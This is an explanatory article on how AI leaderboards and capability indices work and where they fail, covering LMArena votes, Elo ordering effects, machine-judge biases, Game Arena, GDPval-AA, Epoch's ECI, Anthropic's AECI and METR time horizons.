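### Unequal exposure and training data

Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small developer Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more useful to visitors. Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval without necessarily raising its rating, but they give its developer more prompts to learn from.

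Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Developers of fully open-source models, who publish more than the weights, together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles. Most of the gap comes from the definition of "open", because the audit's total rises to 38.6% if it includes the 29.7% for models with only open weights.

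The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other material to see whether the Arena data helps. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model judged these answers, so the experiment does not measure the gain in human votes. The experiment still shows that a developer can improve a model on this kind of prompt without improving it much in general.

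Models also left the site at different rates. The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts and opponents. If the prompts later become harder, that rating may no longer be quite comparable with those of newer models. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

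### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. On one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

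| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive votes, one of the GPT-4 previews had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on ratings because the fit assigns them such a low probability. Even so, removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 battles would raise its rating by only about 0.3 points. The two previews must have been almost exactly level, so this result is more a warning against reading meaning into first place than evidence about the quality of the votes.

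Rankings on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions that experts wrote and judged, were more stable. Huang and colleagues think the careful questions and expert judges probably explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are more stable when the gaps between models are larger, so larger gaps may be another explanation.

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in the mid-November table is less fragile. Removing one of its wins against a close rival would lower its rating by less than a tenth of a point, so cancelling its 4-point lead would mean removing roughly 50 wins, which is still only about 1% of its votes.

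Huang and colleagues studied honest votes, but people can also manipulate the rankings. Arena has filtered out users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025.

### Who votes, and on what

The voters are volunteers, and Chiang and colleagues expected most to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They warned that chat prompts may not represent the work that companies or specialists give to AI. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%.

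The prompts cover a wide range of topics. Chiang and colleagues grouped them into 600, and the largest made up only about 1% of the total. Some topics separate models much better than others. When the researchers had an AI model judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% on prompts about film recommendations.

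Arena now publishes separate rankings for difficult prompts. About a third of prompts qualify as hard, and 5.5% qualify for the stricter "expert" category that Arena introduced in November 2025. Arena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply, which would make sense if many ordinary prompts are too easy for the best models.

Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

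The rise also appeared among people who voted over at least a month, so new and more critical visitors cannot fully explain it. The researchers could not explain it by the language, difficulty or length of the prompts either, although they did not have the prompts' text. They suggest that people came to expect more as other models improved. They estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

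Comparisons between the models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This supports using comparisons to track progress, since a simple approval rate would have missed most of the improvement. Rising standards can still affect ratings slightly if the fit counts "both are bad" votes as ties. If those votes made up 15.5% of the total and there were no other ties, a 100-point lead would shrink to 84 points. At 23.3%, it would shrink to 76.

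### Do voters prefer correct answers?

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against expert judgement. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to compare the answers from 160 random battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced one of two weaker models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The original voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Most disagreements between experts were over prompts that had no single right answer.

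These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model:

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Win rate, voters | Win rate, first expert | Win rate, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, at least as often as most real voters did, unless many of the experts' verdicts were ties. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better, but the right model still won the overall vote in both pairings.

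The voters also understated its lead over Llama 2 13B. Their win rate corresponds to a lead of 254 rating points, while the experts' correspond to 329 and 370. Random mistakes in about one vote in ten would be enough to produce this difference. Today's models make fewer and subtler errors than those of 2024, and voters probably find these errors harder to spot. If so, models with similar ratings at the top of the leaderboard could differ more in accuracy than their ratings suggest.

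The recent rankings fit this explanation but don't prove it. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI's highest-placed model in Arena's mid-November table was 23rd, with 1,485 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost 10 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's own index, but scored slightly lower on Arena, at 1,502 against 1,504. Ordinary chat may rarely require the skills at which the newer models are better, or voters may not notice the improvement.

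Arena has begun to measure some of this with more than votes. Since June 2026, its separate leaderboard for AI agents has used data from real tasks, such as how often a model's commands fail and how often users have to correct it.

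## Ratings from games and machine judges: what controlled tests found

When software decides who wins, researchers can repeat the matches with one thing changed and see how much of a ranking comes from the rating method. Nobody can rerun a month of Arena's votes this way. In a game, the rules determine the winner. For written answers, a language model can act as a machine judge and pick the better of two.

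### The same results in a different order

Early Elo rankings of language models used the game-by-game update from chess, which gives later results more weight. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two models with a known win probability. They started both models at 1400 points, shuffled the same results into different orders, and varied $K$, which sets the size of each update, from 1 to 64.

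Elo ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When its win rate was closer to 50%, ratings computed from a single ordering of the matches often put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large $K$. Averaging over 100 or more orderings fixed most of these errors.

The update rule explains the instability. Even after many games, the measured lead fluctuates around the true lead with a standard deviation of about $13\sqrt{K}$ points. The table shows how often this fluctuation would rank the better model lower after a single ordering of the games.

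| $K$ | Typical error in the lead | Better model wins 55% of games | Better model wins 60% of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 points | 17% | 3% |
| 16 | 53 points | 25% | 9% |
| 32 | 75 points | 32% | 17% |
| 64 | 105 points | 37% | 25% |

By this calculation, even a 60% win rate does not make the ranking entirely reliable at $K$ values common in chess. With $K$ at 16, the final lead is only about as precise as a maximum-likelihood fit to 43 games, so the method loses most of the information in the 1,000 results. A fit to all of them would have a typical error of about 11 points.

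Reshuffling recovers much of the wasted information but adds no new results. The averages over 100 orderings at $K = 16$ have standard errors of about 3 points, which measure only the error due to order. Chance variation in the 1,000 results is a larger source of error.

Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, with A beating B 75% of the time, B beating C 51% of the time, and no games between A and C. With $K$ at 1, the average ratings put C 19 points above B. This may be because the ratings had not settled, a simpler explanation than the failure of transitivity they report. A's wins lower B's rating quickly, while C's rating falls only later, through its games against B. A rough calculation from the update rule puts C about 15 points ahead at this stage. More games would remove the error, and with $K$ at 16, B was rated above C.

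Results from human votes on 400 prompts were similar. One Flan-T5 model beat another 64% to 36%, and their ranking stayed the same at every setting. Two Dolly models split the votes 51% to 49%, and their ratings were volatile. That split is well within sampling error, so no rating method could have established from these votes which Dolly model was better.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend using at least 100 orderings of the results, and a small $K$ for closely matched models. Arena now fits all the results at once, so its ratings don't depend on their order.

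### Cycles in a judge's preferences

A better fit cannot make inconsistent verdicts consistent. AlpacaEval, a popular test of instruction following, uses a machine judge to compare every model's answers with those of one baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and ranks models by their win rate against it. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking depends on which model serves as the baseline.

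*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in the answers of 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. The table gives the share of prompts on which the preferences among three models formed a cycle.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
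|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the others close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| One clearly worst, the others close | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts form one. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-4 Turbo did far better, but its cycles were most common among closely matched models, where reliable verdicts matter most for a ranking. Both judges are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The higher rate of cycles among closely matched models is more likely to persist, because any judge's choice becomes more arbitrary when two answers are nearly equal.

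Most of the inconsistency cancelled out over many prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates among the 20 models contained no cycles, though some odds did not multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It scored 72%, a difference of 33 rating points.

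When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of places. The rankings differ partly because the judge is inconsistent and partly because sampling error reorders close models. A very strong or weak baseline increases the disagreement, since win rates, like pass rates, barely separate models near 0% or 100%. A baseline of middling strength is a better choice.

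### Biases and the corrections tested

Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, this position bias affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it also produced more cycles on the prompts where order changed a verdict.

Judging both orders and averaging the verdicts reduced GPT-4 Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. The same correction slightly increased cycles for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often so close to 50% that small differences determined the winner. GPT-4 Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where swapping the order changed none of its verdicts, so position bias is not the only cause.

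Changing the instructions to the judge helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes cleaning the data used to train the judge instead.

Xu and colleagues had more success with a round robin, in which every model's answers face every other model's, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with Arena's style-adjusted ranking from September 2024. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the published correlations imply the following numbers of pairs in the opposite order from Arena's:

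| Correction for answer length | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| No | 35 | 30 |
| Yes | 17 | 13 |

Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more than the round robin did, partly because the Arena ranking also adjusts for length. The round robin also requires many more comparisons, since a new model in a field of 20 needs 19 sets instead of one. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that finds a new model's place by a kind of binary search, which needs only five sets and agreed with Arena almost as well as the round robin did.

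Swapping the order of the answers does not correct self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. AlpacaEval is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. If self-preference raised the win rate of models in the judge's family from 50% to 60% against equally good models, those models would gain 70 rating points. If each verdict came from one of three judges picked at random, and only one of the three was biased, the gain would fall to about 23 points.

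Artificial Analysis checked the panel of three judges on its legal benchmark for self-preference and found "minimal bias". It does not report the size of that bias in its description of the method. Even a small bias can change the order of closely rated models, since an average advantage of two percentage points adds about 14 rating points.

### Letting the rules decide

A game has a clear winner, so it needs neither a judge nor an answer key, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025, beginning with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* cites contamination and saturation in ordinary benchmarks, and the subjectivity of human votes, as the reasons for the launch.

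The launch event was a knockout between eight models. Each match had up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. For the leaderboard, every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches. If no games end in draws, a model with a 100-point Elo lead would lose about one in seven four-game matches and tie nearly a third. Over a hundred games, it would finish behind less than 1% of the time.

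Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings in both chess and Werewolf, and that they played chess much better than the Gemini 2.5 generation. In poker, the top eight models competed in a tournament of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Google helps run the platform on which its models were leading, but outsiders can inspect the games and the harnesses (the software that connects each model to a game) because both are open source.

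A win means something different in each game. Chess players see the whole board, whereas in poker the luck of the deal can hide a difference in skill, so a precise rating takes more play. In Werewolf, a team game of conversation, villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves. A model can win partly because its teammates are strong or its opponents are easy to deceive. The rules still determine the winner, but the result also depends on other models' judgements.

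Language models have plenty of room to improve at chess, since specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier model, as Google acknowledges. But Stockfish can't write an email, so chess strength alone is weak evidence of wider ability. Among language models, better play might come from better planning in general, as Google hopes, or from more chess in the training data. Telling these apart would require comparing gains in chess with gains on unrelated tasks. Results also depend on how the harness handles illegal moves. Ending the game would reward keeping track of the board, while allowing another try would put more weight on strategy.

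Game ratings can drift when models enter or leave the pool, but games offer good anchors because a fixed program's skill stays the same for years. RTS Arena, which uses a strategy game, rates language models, scripted bots and people on one scale. It updates ratings after each game and starts new players at 1500, so the order of games can affect its rankings.

### Judging professional work

Most professional work has no rules that determine a winner. GDPval-AA, a rating from Artificial Analysis, uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval dataset, which covers 44 occupations. In one task, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, monitor and amplifier. Models work as agents with web access and a computer for running code, and have up to 250 turns per task to submit finished files.

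A judge then compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which models made them. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but Gemini judges every task with audio or video. The files appear in random order, which prevents position bias from consistently favouring one model, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that judging both orders would give more consistent verdicts. The first comparisons match each model with many opponents, and later ones favour pairs with similar ratings.

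Artificial Analysis fits all the verdicts at once using Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission. A tie counts as half a win for each side. If judges picked the worse submission 10% of the time, a model that won 60% of comparisons would lead by 89 points instead of the 70 it would get under standard Bradley–Terry. The company estimates the judges' reliability from past verdicts, so the correction could be wrong if newer submissions are harder to judge.

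The first version of GDPval-AA had Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The second version used human professionals' work as its anchor, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, v2.1, instead anchors the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and its leader has 1866. The 438-point difference between the two leaders does not measure progress, because the judges and the anchor have both changed. Ratings are also harder to interpret without the human anchor, because they no longer show directly how often the judges would prefer a model's work to a professional's.

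Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave these ratings in late November 2026:

| Place | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 ± 26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 ± 25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1856 ± 27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 ± 23 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 5 | 1730 ± 18 |

The first three entries on GDPval-AA are effectively tied, because the margin of error on the difference between any two of them is about 37 points. The top 15 span 136 points, four times Arena's 34, and the leader has an expected score of 69% against the entry in 15th place. Professional tasks may separate models better than ordinary chat does, but part of the difference arises because GDPval-AA lists the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scores 96 points lower at the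 setting just below "max" than at "max" itself.

Self-preference cannot easily explain the whole ranking. OpenAI has a judge on the panel but no model in the top 15, while Meta and Moonshot hold second and third place without a judge. But only 10 points separate the top three, so even a small bias could decide which model comes first.

### Rules and judges as evidence

More matches make ratings from both games and machine judges more precise. In chess, the rules always give the right winner, and the main source of error is luck, which extra games reduce. Extra verdicts from machine judges reduce random mistakes but not any bias the judges share, and the error margins in the GDPval-AA table do not include that bias.

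GDPval-AA covers work that people are paid to do, which chess mostly does not. But unlike a lead at chess, which means winning more games, a lead on GDPval-AA means that the judges more often prefer the model's files. This is evidence of better work only if the judges notice what a professional would, since they could otherwise prefer a polished report with a wrong figure.

This becomes a greater concern as models overtake their judges. Claude Opus 5 is one of the GDPval-AA judges but is 136 points behind the leader on the same tasks. A weaker model may still judge well, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Professionals could test this by comparing a sample of the same submissions and checking the facts. Agreement with Arena's ranking would be a weaker test, since Arena's voters miss errors too.

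Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its main index in October but kept AA-Briefcase, which combines judges' preferences about analysis and presentation with pass/fail checks of specific requirements. The checks depend less on a judge's taste, but models that pass them all will tie on that part of the rating. The index also counts any AA-Briefcase rating above 2500 as 2500, so the open-ended scale has a maximum again.

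## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

One of the competitors in an Elo match can be a question. The AI model wins if it answers correctly, and the question wins otherwise. Chess puzzles are already rated this way, so a player rated 2000 should solve a puzzle rated 1600 about 91% of the time. Replacing the opponent's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula with the question's difficulty gives the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, whose curve explains why pass rates flatten near the top.

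Treating questions as opponents lets a scale continue after its first tests saturate. A new, harder test joins the pool as a stronger opponent, and the scores of models that have taken both the old and new tests show how much harder it is. Arpad Elo connected generations of chess players in the same way, using a few long-lived masters.

### A formula for whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because developers often publish only a total score. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers are among the five authors. The formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

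$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a small range of ability, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow one.

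The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

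A lead of 400 Elo points always means odds of 10 to 1, but the effect of an ECI lead depends on the benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of passing by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues start their estimates of every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit skips the missing pairs, which is harmless if the gaps are unrelated to how well the models would have scored, but developers can choose to publish only their good results. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

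As with Elo ratings, the results don't determine the scale's zero point. They also don't determine the size of a unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those models were about 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

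### Three models and two tests

A model that took both tests lets us compare two others that each took only one. Suppose, for example, that both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

A's score of 50% means its ability equals the old test's difficulty. B's 88% puts its ability 2 units higher, at 2. B scores only 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability, at 3. C's 73% on the new test puts its ability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 5% for A on the new test and about 98% for C on the old one.

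The estimated distance from A to C depends entirely on B. If B scored 97% on the old test instead, its estimated ability would be about 3.5, but a true score of 95% would mean 2.9 and 99% would mean 4.6. An uncertainty of two percentage points either way in B's score would therefore make the estimated abilities of C, and of every later model linked through B, uncertain over a range of 1.7 units.

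One shared model is also not enough to estimate the slopes. If the new test's slope were 2, B (at 27%) and C (at 73%) would each be half a unit from the test's difficulty, and C's ability would be 3 instead of 4. The four scores fit equally well with either slope. A second model that took both tests would make it possible to estimate the slope, since the difference in ability between the two shared models should be the same on each test.

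### When a model passes everything

If C scored higher on the new test, its estimated ability would be 5.9 at 95%, 7.6 at 99% and 9.9 at 99.9%. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate, just as an unbeaten player has no finite Elo rating. If a model passes every task on every test, the data put no upper bound on its ability.

In the Rosetta Stone fit, the penalty on extreme values keeps such estimates finite. The current ECI instead counts a score of 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the difficulty. With a limit of 99%, a perfect score would correspond to 22 points above it. Results on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but Tim H objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the choice of limit still affects the index.

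Epoch also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a very strong model could go without an ECI until someone built harder tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", which is fair when a single benchmark saturates, but the whole index could saturate if new benchmarks stopped arriving.

Faulty answer keys cause the opposite error. The formula assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%, but MMLU's practical ceiling is about 93%. If a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 had that ceiling, even a model that could answer every valid question would be rated only 12 points above the benchmark's difficulty. In practice, the fit would probably shift some of the error onto the benchmark by overestimating its difficulty or underestimating its slope.

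### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks in the index, and a later summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, reports more than 50. The scores below come from an Epoch AI table with data up to August 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
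| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The anchors have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them. GPT-5.1's interval is therefore very narrow, while the leading models' intervals are more than twice as wide.

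Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better, because some of their uncertainty is shared. For example, if the hardest benchmarks are a little harder than estimated, all the leading models move up together. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists direct comparison of models as one benefit of the new method. The Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities, each containing a value for every model. The share of sets in which one model beats another gives the probability that it is better, accounting for the shared uncertainty.

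In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, 8 points above the 166 that Lee had reported for GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark where GPT-6 Astra scores 50%, this lead would give Fable 5.2 an expected score of 65% with WeirdML's slope and 84% with ARC-AGI's. Some of the gap may come from refitting, because every new result can change every model's score and Epoch had only recently adopted the Bayesian method. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in the August table but 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

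The estimated trend also depends on which models it includes. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that the frontier had risen by 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At 14 or 15.5 points a year, the gap between the leaders in the August table is at most about a month of progress.

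Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This linearity follows from the assumed logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well (an $R^2$ of 0.868 in cross-validation, against 0.864 for the logistic). The data therefore do not determine exactly how far apart two abilities are, even where their order is clear.

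### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its version, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses Epoch's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the fit covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* says that Anthropic's system cards show the results only as a chart, so its author had to read the values off the chart.

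Kaplan's December post gave figures for some of the same models that Epoch has rated, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Epoch's ECI | Anthropic's AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | 143 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 147 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 179.4 |

The gap is at most 2 points for the older models but 5 to 11 for the newest. The estimated difficulties and slopes depend on which benchmarks are used, and few results connect Anthropic's internal tests to public ones. Anthropic also tests Claude in its best internal configuration. The last three rows are all Claude models, so we can't tell from the table whether the AECI favours Claude or spreads all frontier models further apart.

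A score of 175 on one index is therefore not comparable to 174 on the other. The AECI can still show whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, as long as the tests and settings stay consistent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 presents the AECI trend in its assessment of AI research and development. Outsiders can refit Epoch's index with its public code, but they would need Anthropic's internal results to refit the AECI.

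### Working time as the unit

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands, the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. It is closely related to an item response model, except that the difficulty of each task comes from timing people instead of from the models' results. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, the formula is

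$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

When $t = h$ the chance is 50%. The curve is again logistic, with the logarithm of time as the difficulty. METR can place a new model on the scale without comparing it with any other model, but somebody has to find out how long the tasks take.

The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that METR paid people extra for speed or success in the original 2025 study and gave them up to eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Leaving out people who failed probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. METR then gave the tasks to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every seven months.

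METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored, and revised 53 others. The new set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a small effect. The estimates below are in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
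|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

With METR's new tasks, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Human working time is a familiar unit, but the result still depends on the choice of tasks, because two tasks that take people equally long can be very different for a model.

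### The end of the task list

The extra tasks narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's interval considerably, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* already describes the task set as nearly saturated. It reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

A simplified example shows why METR's interval for that model was so wide. Suppose METR tests a model on 30 tasks that each take people 16 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles (a $\beta$ of 1):

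| Tasks passed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 16 hours |
| 16 of 30 | 18 hours |
| 27 of 30 | 144 hours |
| 28 of 30 | 224 hours |
| 29 of 30 | 464 hours |
| 30 of 30 | No upper limit |

One more success adds about two hours to the estimate in the middle of the range, but can double it near the top. The 95% interval for a model that passes 15 tasks runs from 7 to 35 hours, while the interval for one that passes 28 runs from 56 to about 1,900 hours. Most of the second interval comes from extending the curve to tasks far longer than any in the test, so it also depends on $\beta$ staying the same for those tasks.

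The length of the longest tasks is uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If the tasks in the example really took people 24 hours, every horizon in the table would be 50% longer. Testing a model more times doesn't reduce this error.

METR acknowledges that the latest models fail few of its tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that METR needs to build longer tasks, since most of those behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's results for 26 models. The newest record on that chart dates from April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch can add a harder benchmark from any source to its index, whereas METR needs new tasks with known human times, and getting a reliable time for a month-long task requires months of work from several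 people.

### One ability behind every score

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's ability. They chose one because it was the simplest version to try and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average, rising to 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula would predict new scores, because they are calculated on the same scores used to fit it, but the cross-validation result is evidence that it can also predict scores left out of the fit.

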